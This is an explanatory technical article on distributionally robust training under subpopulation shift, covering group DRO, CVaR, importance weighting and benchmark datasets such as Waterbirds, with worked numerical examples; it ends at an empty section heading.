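# Distributionally robust training when subpopulation frequencies change between training and test

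## Training and test data with the same subpopulations in different proportions

Distributionally robust training is a family of methods for building machine learning models that keep working when the make-up of the data changes between training and use. In one common change, every kind of case that turns up in use also occurs in the training data, but in a different proportion. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, describe a health risk model trained on data from academic medical centres, where a minority group makes up 10% of patients, and then used in a region where the same group makes up 30%. The patients within each group are the same sort of people in both settings.

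Subpopulation shift occurs when training and test data contain the same subpopulations, or groups, in different proportions. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training set, so small groups have little influence on the result. Robust training instead minimises the error on the least favourable mixture of the groups. The best-known version is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied to large image and text classifiers. Judging the benefits and drawbacks of such a method requires knowing how a model's error depends on the groups' proportions.

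### The risk on a mixture of groups

Let the data fall into groups, numbered by $g$. Each group has its own distribution $P_g$ over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$. In most of the experiments a group is a label together with one further attribute, for instance waterbirds in front of a land background. The training data come from a source distribution and the test data from a target distribution, and both are mixtures of the same groups:

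$$P_{source} = \sum_g a_g P_g, \qquad P_{target} = \sum_g b_g P_g.$$

The shares $a_g$ are non-negative and add up to one, and the same is true of the shares $b_g$. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark study of 20 training methods, uses the same pair of mixtures. It also allows groups defined by the label alone, which covers a disease that is rarer in the training data than in the clinic.

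Both formulas use the same $P_g$, which is a strong assumption. In the hospital example, it fails if the new region's minority patients are older than those at the academic centres, or if the region's doctors record the diagnosis differently. None of the methods described below protects against such changes.

A loss function gives each prediction a penalty, and the risk of a model is its expected loss. Write $R_g$ for the risk on group $g$. The risk on the source is then the weighted average $\sum_g a_g R_g$, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard training procedure, minimises an estimate of it: the average loss over the training examples. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R_g$ is the error rate on the group and $1 - R_g$ is the group's accuracy. (Networks train on a smoother loss, usually cross-entropy, and researchers count the errors afterwards.)

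Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest one. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, also report adjusted accuracy, the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, which equals the accuracy on a target where all groups have the same share.

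Now hold the model fixed and subtract its source risk from its target risk:

$$R_{target} - R_{source} = \sum_g (b_g - a_g)\, R_g.$$

Both sets of shares add up to one, so whatever some groups gain the others lose. The total amount that changes hands is the total variation distance between the shares,

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_g |b_g - a_g|.$$

The change in risk is therefore $d$ times a difference between two averages: the average risk of the groups that gained share, minus the average risk of the groups that lost it, each group counting in proportion to its gain or loss. Both averages lie somewhere between the smallest and the largest group risk, which gives the bound

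$$|R_{target} - R_{source}| \le d \,(\max_g R_g - \min_g R_g).$$

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove the formula and the bound. They add a factor between −1 and 1 for the direction of the change. The factor is negative when the easy groups grow, in which case the model does better in use than on the source. With two groups, one share rises by as much as the other falls, and the bound holds with equality.

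The people who build the model usually cannot control $d$, but the spread of the group risks depends on the model, so training can reduce it. A small spread is not useful by itself, because a model that is equally bad on every group has a spread of zero. This is a reason to minimise the highest group risk instead of the differences between groups.

### Two classifiers compared

Suppose the source has two groups with shares of 95% and 5%. Classifier A errs on 2% of the large group and 62% of the small one, while classifier B errs on 8% of both. On the source, A's error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 62% = 5% and B's is 8%, so ERM would choose A. A would also have the lower error rate on a held-out test set from the same source.

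| Share of the small group in the target | Error rate of A | Error rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (as in the source) | 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 8% | 8% |
| 20% | 14% | 8% |
| 50% | 32% | 8% |
| 100% | 62% | 8% |

At equal shares, A errs on 32% of cases. The rise of 27 points matches the formula because the shares moved by 0.45, the group risks differ by 0.60, and 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27. B has the same risk in each group, so changing the shares does not affect its error rate.

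The worst-group accuracies are 38% for A and 92% for B, a difference that can't be seen in the source average. *ProME* (2026), a paper on training without group labels, judges whether a predictor is usable by its accuracy on the weakest group. That is a judgement about the stakes and doesn't follow from the accuracies alone. If the small group stays below 10% of the target and errors are equally serious in every group, A is the better classifier. Choosing B gives up three points of accuracy on the source as insurance in case either condition fails, which may or may not be worthwhile.

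*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) shows the same trade-off in models that predict survival times. It simulates two hidden groups that make up 95% and 5% of the 3,000 training cases, and 80% and 20% of the 5,000 test cases. Over 20 runs, two robust methods could raise the worst group's C-index, a measure of how often a model ranks two patients in the right order, but this lowered the overall C-index. The sizes of the gain and loss depended on the robustness parameter.

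We should expect ordinary training on imbalanced data to produce classifiers like A, and Kim and colleagues give a short argument for why. Suppose a label has two equally common values, and a feature, such as the background of a picture, matches the label throughout group 1 and contradicts it throughout group 2. If group 1 has share $\rho$, the correlation between feature and label in the source is $2\rho - 1$, which is 0 when $\rho$ is 50% and 0.9 when it is 95%. Let $f_\rho$ be the model with the lowest average risk at that share. The difference $R_2(f_\rho) - R_1(f_\rho)$ never decreases as $\rho$ increases.

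The proof compares the best model at a lower share with the best model at a higher share. Each does at least as well as the other at its own share. Adding these two inequalities and cancelling terms shows that the difference between the groups is at least as large at the higher share. If the groups are equal at 50%, the gap therefore widens or stays the same as the share rises. The size of the gap does not follow from this argument, and if a single model is best for both groups, the imbalance does no harm, at least with unlimited data.

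The gap can be large even for recent models. Kim and colleagues ran simulations with TabPFN, a pretrained network that makes predictions for new rows of a table from a set of labelled rows. Two majority groups each made up 45% of the training data and two minority groups each made up 5%, while each of the four made up 25% of the test data, so $d$ is 0.40. Averaged over 50 runs, mean group accuracy was about 66% and worst-group accuracy was about 31%.

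### When the target shares are known

If somebody knows the target shares, there is a classical remedy. Multiply the loss of every training example from group $g$ by $b_g / a_g$. The expected weighted loss on the source is then

$$\sum_g a_g \,\frac{b_g}{a_g}\, R_g = \sum_g b_g R_g,$$

which is the risk on the target. This is importance weighting. For a target with equal shares, the examples in the two-classifier case get weights of about 0.53 and 10, the weighted error of A comes out at 32%, and a training procedure that minimises it would choose B.

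This solves the estimation problem in principle, but when the training set is finite, a few examples carry much of the weight. With 1,000 training examples, the 50 from the small group receive half of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size (one divided by the sum of the squared weights, after scaling them to add up to one), the weighted average is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 190 examples.

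Asiaee and Aryan work out how far to go. Let $\lambda$ be the total weight on the minority group, $a$ and $b$ its source and target shares, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ the numbers of minority and majority examples. They bound the expected shortfall from the best possible target risk by

$$C_{bias}\,(\lambda - b)^2 + C_{var}\left(\frac{\lambda^2}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{n_0}\right).$$

The first term is the error from training for the wrong mixture, and the second is the error from noise. The minimum is at $\lambda^* = (1-\gamma)\, b + \gamma\, a$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the best weight is between the target share $b$ and the source share $a$. It moves towards the source share when there are few minority examples or when similar models suit both groups. As both groups grow without limit, $\gamma$ goes to zero and full weighting becomes optimal. If $\gamma$ were 0.2 in the example with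 1,000 training cases, the small group would get 41% of the weight instead of 50%, and the effective sample size would rise from 190 to about 268.

Asiaee and Aryan suggest choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation, in steps of 0.1. Their proof assumes a convex loss and a strongly convex regularisation term, so it covers logistic regression but not deep networks. Their analysis also minimises an upper bound on the true risk, and the resulting weight may not minimise the true risk itself.

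In a model studied by Pan and colleagues, matching the target's shares is only one of many ways to get a good classifier. They modelled the features as Gaussian, with four groups that had equal shares in the target, and calculated the adjusted accuracy of the optimal linear classifier for 49³ (about 118,000) combinations of training shares. Equal training shares gave 0.921, but the best tenth of the combinations all scored at least 0.918, and some that did about as well as equal shares were far from balanced. The calculation leaves out sampling noise, so small samples can't explain the near-ties.

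All of this requires knowing the shares $b_g$, for example from a census or from a policy that fixes them, and often they are unknown. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, consider a language model trained on news, fiction and reviews that may later be applied to restaurant reviews alone. Fitting a separate model to each application would require knowing the application in advance, which nobody does. Weights that suit one target can be badly wrong for another. Robust training is meant for this situation, since it minimises the largest risk over a set of possible targets, called the uncertainty set. Asiaee and Aryan likewise assign weighting to known shares and DRO to uncertain ones.

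### What the source and the target must have in common

For the ratio $b_g / a_g$ to exist, every group with a positive share in the target must also have a positive share in the source. The two distributions overlap in this sense. Oren and colleagues note in a footnote that their assumption concerns distributions, so the training and test sets need not share any examples. A new photograph of a gull on a forest path is covered if the source produces such photographs at any nonzero rate.

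Oren and colleagues measure overlap by a fraction $\alpha$, and count a target as covered if the source equals $\alpha$ parts of that target and $1 - \alpha$ parts of something else. For the source with shares of 95% and 5% and a target with equal shares, the largest possible $\alpha$ is 0.10, because half of that tenth comes from the small group, which uses up its entire 5% share of the source. The largest importance weight was 10, which is $1/\alpha$, so low overlap is equivalent to a large maximum weight.

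A subpopulation absent from the training data has $a_g = 0$ and $b_g > 0$. Yang and colleagues call this case attribute generalisation, and benchmarks such as BREEDS are designed to include it. The ratio $b_g / a_g$ is then undefined, $R_g$ cannot be estimated from training losses, and target accuracy can fall below the accuracy on the worst source group.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Three datasets recur throughout the experiments. In each, the groups are the combinations of a label and a spurious attribute, a feature that correlates with the label in the source but not reliably in the target.

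Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in the CUB dataset and pasting them onto backgrounds from the Places dataset. The label is waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) or landbird, and the spurious attribute is the background, which is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. Because landbirds are much more common, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

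CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images.

Each MultiNLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers often used negations when they wrote contradictions, so the spurious attribute is whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Three labels and two attribute values make six groups. The smallest group, entailment with a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

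The table gives the largest and smallest groups as Yang and colleagues list them, and the test accuracies Sagawa and colleagues obtained with ERM in 2019. Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the first two datasets and the language model BERT on the third, and trained the networks until they fitted almost every training example.

| Dataset | Largest group | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
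|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3,498 (73.0%) | 56 (1.2%) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 71,629 (44.0%) | 1,387 (0.9%) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67,376 (32.7%) | 1,521 (0.7%) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

A classifier can have an average accuracy of 97.3% and still misclassify 40% of the examples in a small group. If the group makes up 1.2% of the data, those errors add less than half a percentage point to the average error.

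The three datasets differ in whether the group shares actually change between training and test. They do change in Waterbirds, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water in the test set but not in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues could arrange this because they made the images themselves. They compute average accuracy by weighting the group accuracies by the training shares, which gives $\sum_g a_g (1 - R_g)$. For MultiNLI, they pooled the available data, shuffled them and set aside 30% for testing, so the groups have about the same shares in the test set as in training. The shift enters only when the results are read group by group.

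Balancing the test set also makes the estimate of worst-group accuracy less noisy. If the Waterbirds test set had the same proportions as the training set, about 68 of its 5,794 images would show waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 60% on 68 images has a standard error of about six points. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard error of 1.9 points for an ERM model on the balanced set. The Waterbirds validation set they used to choose training settings is balanced in the same way. They warn that practitioners who hold out part of a skewed training set for validation should expect choosing settings to be harder and noisier.

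## Which test distributions to guard against

Training for worst-group accuracy is one case of a more general problem, in which the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ may be any set of target distributions. Write $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on one example. The objective of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; E_{(x,y) \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

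The supremum of the risk over $\mathcal{U}$ bounds the risk on the true target if the target belongs to $\mathcal{U}$, but guarantees nothing if it doesn't. When $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the source, the objective is the ordinary risk, which ERM estimates.

Distributionally robust training is often described as a game in which a learner picks the model and an adversary then picks the distribution with the highest loss. The adversary is only a way of describing the maximum, but it is useful for comparing uncertainty sets, which differ mainly in which distributions the adversary can pick.

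### Reweighting single examples

In the loosest of these sets, the adversary may give every single example its own weight. For a target $Q$ and a source $P$, let $r(x,y)$ be the ratio of their densities, so that $r = 3$ for an example that is three times as common in the target. An f-divergence measures how far these weights are from 1:

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = E_P[f(r(x,y))],$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1) = 0$. The choice $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the Pearson divergence. The uncertainty set, an f-divergence ball, contains every $Q$ with $D_f(Q \,\|\, P) \le \delta$. The weights have to be non-negative and average 1, and the radius $\delta$ limits how uneven they can be. The adversary can't add examples that the source never produces. (Sets built on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, do allow that.)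 Otherwise it may pick out examples one by one, including particular examples within a group.

For the Pearson divergence with radius $\delta$, the worst-case risk is the average loss plus $\sqrt{\delta}$ times the standard deviation of the loss over the source. This holds until the radius is large enough that one of the weights reaches zero.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, comes from a simpler rule: no weight may exceed $1/\alpha$, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The set therefore contains every target whose overlap with the source, as measured earlier, is at least $\alpha$. The adversary's best move is to put the maximum weight on the examples with the highest losses, so CVaR is the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the source. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write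 it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \inf_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha} E_P\big[(\ell(\theta; x, y) - \eta)_+\big] \right\},$$

where $(u)_+$ is $u$ if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The best $\eta$ is the threshold that cuts off the worst fraction. With four equally likely examples, losses of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold $\eta = 3$ gives $3 + 2 \times 7/4 = 6.5$, which is the average of 3 and 10. At $\alpha = 1$ CVaR equals the ordinary risk, and as $\alpha$ goes to zero it approaches the largest loss.

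The f-divergence balls behave in much the same way. Duchi and Namkoong consider functions $f$ that grow like $t^k$, with $k > 1$, and show that the worst-case risk is

$$\inf_\eta \left\{ \eta + c\, E_P\big[(\ell(\theta; x, y) - \eta)_+^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*} \right\}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1},$$

with a constant $c$ that grows with the radius. Losses below the threshold again have no influence. For values of $k$ close to 1 the set is larger and the highest losses count for more, and CVaR is the limit as $k$ goes to infinity.

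### When the loss only counts errors

CVaR can be used without knowing the groups. The set includes every group with a share of at least $\alpha$, so the risk of any such group can't exceed the CVaR. For classifiers, though, minimising this bound may not help the small groups.

The reason comes from three theorems in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018). Theorem 1 concerns the 0-1 loss, which only counts errors. Suppose we take any worst-case weights in an f-divergence ball and average them separately over the misclassified examples and the correctly classified ones. The expected loss stays the same because every error has the same loss, and the divergence can't rise because $f$ is convex. So the adversary needs only two weights, one for errors and one for correct answers. It can raise the risk only by moving probability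 from correct answers to errors, so the worst-case risk depends on the classifier only through its error rate on the source.

Hu and colleagues then show that the worst-case risk increases strictly with the error rate until the risk reaches 1, where it stays. Below 1, worst-case risk and ordinary risk rank classifiers in the same order. Someone who uses the worst-case 0-1 risk to choose a regularisation strength will therefore choose the setting with the fewest errors on the source.

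For CVaR the relationship is explicit. The adversary can multiply the weight of each error by at most $1/\alpha$, so, as *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) also derives,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(1, \; \frac{\text{error rate}}{\alpha}\right).$$

Classifiers A and B from the earlier example have error rates of 5% and 8% on the source, so at $\alpha = 0.2$ the CVaR is 25% for A and 40% for B. Minimising CVaR therefore selects A, as ERM does, whereas minimising worst-group risk selects B, because that risk is 62% for A and 8% for B.

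B's error on the source is 8%, and 7.6 of those 8 percentage points come from the large group. The adversary raises the error to 40% by making the misclassified examples five times as common and leaving out many of the correctly classified ones. This changes the distribution inside the large group, which would stay fixed if only the group proportions changed. The adversary gains nothing by favoring the small group, because an error there counts no more than an error elsewhere.

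A smaller $\alpha$ does not help. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the share of the small group, both classifiers have a CVaR of 100%, so the criterion doesn't distinguish them. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) describes how this can happen in general. Every classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR, and if all the available classifiers have error rates of at least $\alpha$, they are all optimal under CVaR. When the lowest error rate is below $\alpha$, CVaR and the error rate have exactly the same minimisers.

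Randomising predictions can lower CVaR without changing the average error rate. Suppose there are ten equally likely examples and ten classifiers, each wrong on a different example. Each classifier has an error rate of 10% and, at $\alpha = 0.2$, a CVaR of 50%. Picking a classifier at random for every prediction gives each example a 10% chance of an error, so the CVaR falls to 10% while the average error stays the same. *Boosted CVaR Classification* proves that a randomised model never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic model with the same average error.

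### What a smooth training loss changes

Theorem 1 does not cover the smooth losses used in training, which penalise a confident error more than a narrow one. Theorem 2 does, under strong assumptions: the true source distribution is available, the model can be any measurable function, $f$ is differentiable, and the loss belongs to a class that includes the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses. These losses are classification-calibrated, meaning that minimising the ordinary expected loss over all functions gives the Bayes-optimal classifier, which predicts the most probable label for each input. Hu and colleagues prove that robust training gives the same predictions as this classifier on almost all inputs that the worst-case distribution can produce. At least one solution also matches the Bayes-optimal classifier on almost all inputs from the source.

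The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robust classifier predicts a label that is not the most probable one for some input. Since the loss is calibrated, the adversary must have given this label so much extra weight that it overtook the more probable one. But the classifier's loss is lower on the label it predicts, so the adversary could raise the loss without raising the divergence by shifting a little weight to the more probable label. The original weights therefore can't have been the worst case.

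Theorem 3 applies to finite data and to restricted models, including deep networks, provided that the output is a single number, as in binary classification. In this setting, every stationary point of robust training (a point where the gradient of the training objective is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, meaning one whose slope is the old slope times a non-decreasing function of the old loss. This is because the adversary gives larger weights to examples with larger losses, and multiplying an example's gradient by such a weight has the same effect as changing the loss function.

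For a Kullback–Leibler ball, the worst-case weights are proportional to $\exp(\ell/\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ depends on the radius, and the matching steeper loss is also $\exp(\ell/\gamma)$, up to constants. For a margin $m$, which is positive for a correct prediction and negative for an error, the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. With $\gamma = 1$, the steeper loss becomes $1 + e^{-m}$, the exponential loss plus a constant. An example with a margin of −3 has a logistic loss of about 3 and an exponential loss of about 20. If that example is mislabeled, robust training puts much more weight on fitting the wrong label than ordinary training does.

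Minimizing the exponential loss, a standard classification loss, still fits the classifier to the source distribution. Under a mild condition, which always holds for the Kullback–Leibler ball, so does minimizing any steeper version of a convex calibrated margin loss. Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good. In regression, where training and testing usually use the same loss, they accept that the robustness can be real, but with high sensitivity to outliers.

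Theorem 3 does not imply that robust training and ERM produce the same classifier. When the model can't represent the Bayes-optimal classifier, different losses lead to different compromises, and some may happen to suit the small groups. Hu and colleagues found such cases when they trained linear models on eight datasets with a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5 and measured the error rate after the worst reweighting of the classes within that radius. Example-level robust training lowered this error from 62.3% to 53.5% on a small blood-donation dataset and from 36.6% to 34.7% on a letter-recognition dataset. It made no difference on one dataset and had a higher average error than ERM on the other five.

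### Changing only the shares of known groups

Hu and colleagues trace the trouble to the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately. Their remedy is to fix each group's distribution and let the adversary change only the groups' shares. Somebody has to supply the groups, which may be classes, subcategories of a class, or the times and places of data collection. The adversary then chooses one weight per group, and an f-divergence limits how far the new shares may be from the old ones. For the Pearson divergence and a moderate radius, the worst-case risk is

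$$R + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_g a_g (R_g - R)^2}, \qquad R = \sum_g a_g R_g.$$

The second term is the standard deviation of the risk across groups, so errors spread evenly over the groups add nothing to it. With $\delta = 0.5$, the result is 14.2% for A and 8% for B. The ball of the same radius over single examples reverses the ranking, giving 20.4% for A and 27.2% for B.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, this restriction had a much larger effect than example-level robustness. On a dataset of incomes from the US census, the error under the worst reweighting of the classes was 30.4% for both ERM and example-level training and 19.1% for group-level training, which raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. On all four datasets with subcategories as groups, group-level training had the lowest worst-case error and example-level training had a higher average than ERM. Group-level training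 sometimes increased the ordinary error substantially. On the letter dataset with subcategories, it almost doubled the ordinary error, from 17.5% to 34.2%, while reducing the worst-case error from 52.1% to 43.0%. The test also favours the group-level method because it uses the same groups and radius as the training.

Sagawa and colleagues drop the limit on how far the shares may move. The uncertainty set of group DRO contains all mixtures of the known groups:

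$$\mathcal{U} = \left\{ \sum_g q_g P_g \; : \; q_g \ge 0, \; \sum_g q_g = 1 \right\}.$$

The possible vectors of group shares form a simplex, which is a line segment for two groups, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner is a test distribution with only one group.

The risk on a mixture is $\sum_g q_g R_g$, which is linear in the shares. Suppose the adversary splits its shares between a group with a risk of 62% and one with a risk of 2%. Every percentage point that it moves to the first group raises the average, so it keeps moving until nothing is left in the second. In general, a linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum at a corner, and the robust objective becomes

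$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; R_g(\theta).$$

In Waterbirds, this means that the worst case over infinitely many mixtures depends only on the four group risks. The objective no longer includes the source shares $a_g$, so a group with 1% of the data can determine the result just as well as one with 70%.

### Leaving out targets made of tiny groups

That indifference to size is not always desirable. A text collection may contain a cluster of broken web pages with a share of one in a thousand, and few people would design a language model for a target that consists of nothing else. Oren and colleagues apply the rule behind CVaR to topics instead of sentences. The adversary may choose any shares $q_g$ that satisfy

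$$\alpha\, q_g \le a_g \quad \text{for every group } g.$$

No group's share of the target can exceed $1/\alpha$ times its share of the source, so a group can make up the whole target only if its source share is at least $\alpha$.

A greedy rule finds the worst case. It goes through the groups from highest loss to lowest, giving each as much share as its cap $a_g/\alpha$ allows, until the shares add up to one. No other allocation gives a higher average loss, since moving share from a group with a higher loss to one with a lower loss reduces the average.

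Let $\alpha$ be 0.2, and let three topics have losses of 40, 30 and 60 and source shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The caps are 1, 3.5 and 0.5. The third topic has the highest loss and gets 0.5, its cap. The first topic could take a share of up to 1 but gets the 0.5 that remains, and the second topic gets nothing. The worst-case shares are therefore 0.5, 0 and 0.5, with an average loss of 50. The average on the source is 35, and the full simplex would give 60. (Oren and colleagues print this example with a second share of 0.8, which makes the shares add up to 1.1. The allocation is the same.)

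At $\alpha = 1$, the capped set contains only the source distribution. When $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share of the source, the set contains every mixture of the groups. Classifier B has a lower worst-case error over the set than classifier A whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.5, because the small group can then make up more than 10% of the target, the share at which the two classifiers have equal error rates.

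| What the adversary may do | Worst-case risk of A | Worst-case risk of B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (source only) | 5% | 8% |
| Reweight examples, Pearson radius 0.5 | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| Reweight examples by at most a factor of 5 (CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$) | 25% | 40% |
| Reweight groups, Pearson radius 0.5 | 14.2% | 8% |
| Reweight groups by at most a factor of 5 (capped set, $\alpha = 0.2$) | 17% | 8% |
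| Choose any mixture of the groups (group DRO) | 62% | 8% |

### Earlier and parallel work in regression

The idea of fitting one model for the worst of several groups is older than its use in neural networks. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, studied linear regression on data whose coefficients vary, for example between periods of time. Let $b$ be the true coefficient vector in one group, $\beta$ the vector that the statistician uses everywhere, and $\Sigma$ the matrix of second moments of the predictors. The explained variance in that group is

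$$V(\beta; b) = 2\beta^\top \Sigma b - \beta^\top \Sigma \beta.$$

The explained variance in a group is how much $\beta$ reduces the mean squared error compared with always predicting zero. The maximin effect is the $\beta$ that maximises the smallest explained variance over all groups.

One of their examples has two independent standard normal predictors. The coefficient of the first is always 1, and the coefficient of the second varies uniformly between −4 and 6. Ordinary least squares estimates the average coefficients, $(1, 1)$. The explained variance of this fit is twice the true second coefficient, so it ranges from −8 to 12. It is negative for 40% of the coefficient's range, where the fitted model is worse than predicting zero. The maximin effect is $(1, 0)$, which drops the predictor whose effect changes sign and has an explained variance of 1 everywhere.

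Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that, in general, the maximin effect is the point closest to zero in the convex hull of the groups' coefficients, with distance measured by $\Sigma$. If the hull contains zero, the maximin effect is zero and no linear model beats the constant prediction in every group. They regard a maximin effect of zero as a warning that an ordinary regression on the pooled data would be misleading.

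Unlike group DRO's criterion, this one subtracts a baseline's error in each group before taking the maximum. If one group's responses are so noisy that its squared error is the largest for every $\beta$, minimising the largest squared error means fitting that group alone. The noise cancels in the explained variance because it adds the same amount to the model's error and the baseline's. A similar problem arises in language modelling when topics differ in difficulty.

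If the groups are unknown, Meinshausen and Bühlmann propose constructing groups, for instance from consecutive blocks of observations. Their recovery theorem requires at least one block for each coefficient vector that determines the solution, containing only observations with that vector. They tested this on minute-by-minute forecasts of the euro–dollar exchange rate, with 60 predictors, more than half a million training observations and three blocks. The least squares model did well early in the training period, then declined, and did much worse on later test data. The maximin model performed about as well on the test data as in training. The example shows that large samples don't protect against changing coefficients, though it covers only one series with one split into training and test periods.

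Duchi and Namkoong show that, under certain conditions, minimising CVaR can approach the worst-group solution without dividing the data into groups. In one example, the data come from several populations with different means and the same normal noise, and the task is to pick one point with a low squared distance to the observations. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the minimiser of CVaR moves from the overall mean to the centre of the smallest ball containing all the population means, which is also the best point for the worst population. With means of 0 and 10 and shares of 95% and 5%, it moves from 0.5 to 5. They prove a similar limit for linear regression.

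Duchi and Namkoong's result is consistent with Hu and colleagues' theorems. Squared error grows with the distance between prediction and target, so the highest losses indicate which population the model fits worst, whereas the 0-1 loss is the same for every error. Duchi and Namkoong call their examples stylised, and their result is a limit at which CVaR depends on fewer and fewer observations.

At ordinary values of $\alpha$, noise can make CVaR upweight the wrong examples even in regression. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) gives an example with one predictor $x$ and a model $\theta x$ with no intercept. For 85% of the data, $x$ is positive and the response is $x$ plus heavy noise. For the other 15%, $x$ is negative and the response is exactly $-x$. ERM gives $\theta = 1$, which fits the majority, and the average absolute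 error is about 0.8 on the majority and 1 on the minority. CVaR over single examples does not correct this well, because many of the highest losses come from majority points with large noise.

Duchi and colleagues therefore restrict the adversary to the inputs. It may choose any subpopulation of inputs with a share of at least $\alpha_0$, but the distribution of the response given the input stays fixed. The worst-case risk is then the CVaR of the conditional risk, which is the loss at each input averaged over the noise. In the example, this adversary picks the minority, and the robust solution is near $\theta = 0$.

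If the only input that may shift is a group label, the conditional risk is $R_g$ and the set is the same as Oren and colleagues' capped set. With richer inputs, the set covers subpopulations nobody has named. The conditional risk is then hard to estimate because most inputs occur only once. Duchi and colleagues assume that it varies smoothly, so that neighbouring examples carry information about each other. When the input completely determines the label, as it nearly does in bird photographs, there is no noise to average out, and without the smoothness assumption the method would reduce to CVaR over examples.

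Smoothness helps less when the input has many dimensions. The guaranteed error shrinks at best like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $n$ examples and $d$ input dimensions, so with ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as much data. Duchi and colleagues observed much better results in practice and conjecture that the bound is too cautious. They also doubt that the distribution of the response given the input always stays fixed. In predicting whether offenders will reoffend, income and location may differ between racial groups and affect the outcome. If the data don't record them, the same recorded input can correspond to different outcomes in different groups.

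### Coverage and pessimism

A larger uncertainty set covers more test distributions, but the model that does best on the worst of them may be a poor choice for the ones that occur in practice. Oren and colleagues illustrate this with a toy language of six sentences, one of them ungrammatical and very rare. With a small enough $\alpha$, CVaR over sentences makes all six equally likely. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the ungrammatical sentence gains probability at the expense of the valid ones. CVaR over topics reweights whole topics, so it can't upweight that sentence alone.

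Guarding against a larger set of test distributions also takes more data. For the divergences that grow like $t^k$, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the excess worst-case risk falls roughly like $n^{-1/2}$ when $k$ is at least 2, but only like $n^{-1/3}$ when $k$ is 1.5. Halving the excess risk therefore takes about four times as many examples when $k$ is at least 2, and about eight times as many when $k$ is 1.5. Their lower bounds match these rates up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can improve on them much in general.

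In their simulations, they trained linear classifiers on 100 examples and then gradually rotated the rule that generates the labels. Without rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss and the most robust setting, $k = 1.5$, had the highest. Large rotations reversed this order. Some of the robust classifier's gain may come from less confident predictions, since the simulations measured hinge loss rather than error rate, and hinge loss penalises confident errors more heavily.

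No theory settles how large the set of test distributions should be, and Duchi and Namkoong call the choice an important open question. One of their heuristics is to divide the data into five equal parts by the value of the response and choose the size that does best on the worst part in held-out data. Another is to tune the size on a small sample from a subpopulation known to be difficult. Both use variation within the available data as a stand-in for the unknown test distribution.

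With group sets, much of the decision is how finely to divide the data. If every training example is its own group, the capped set is CVaR over examples, and the simplex leads to minimising the largest single loss. If the groups are coarse, the adversary has few ways to reweight the data, so the guarantee covers a narrow range of test distributions. In Sagawa and colleagues' dataset, waterbirds on land form one group, whether the land is a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. A target with only bamboo forests is not a mixture of the four groups, so the worst-group risk does not bound the risk there. Splitting the group by type of forest would extend the guarantee to that target, but the two new groups would have only 56 training images between them.

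## The group DRO training algorithm and how much data it needs

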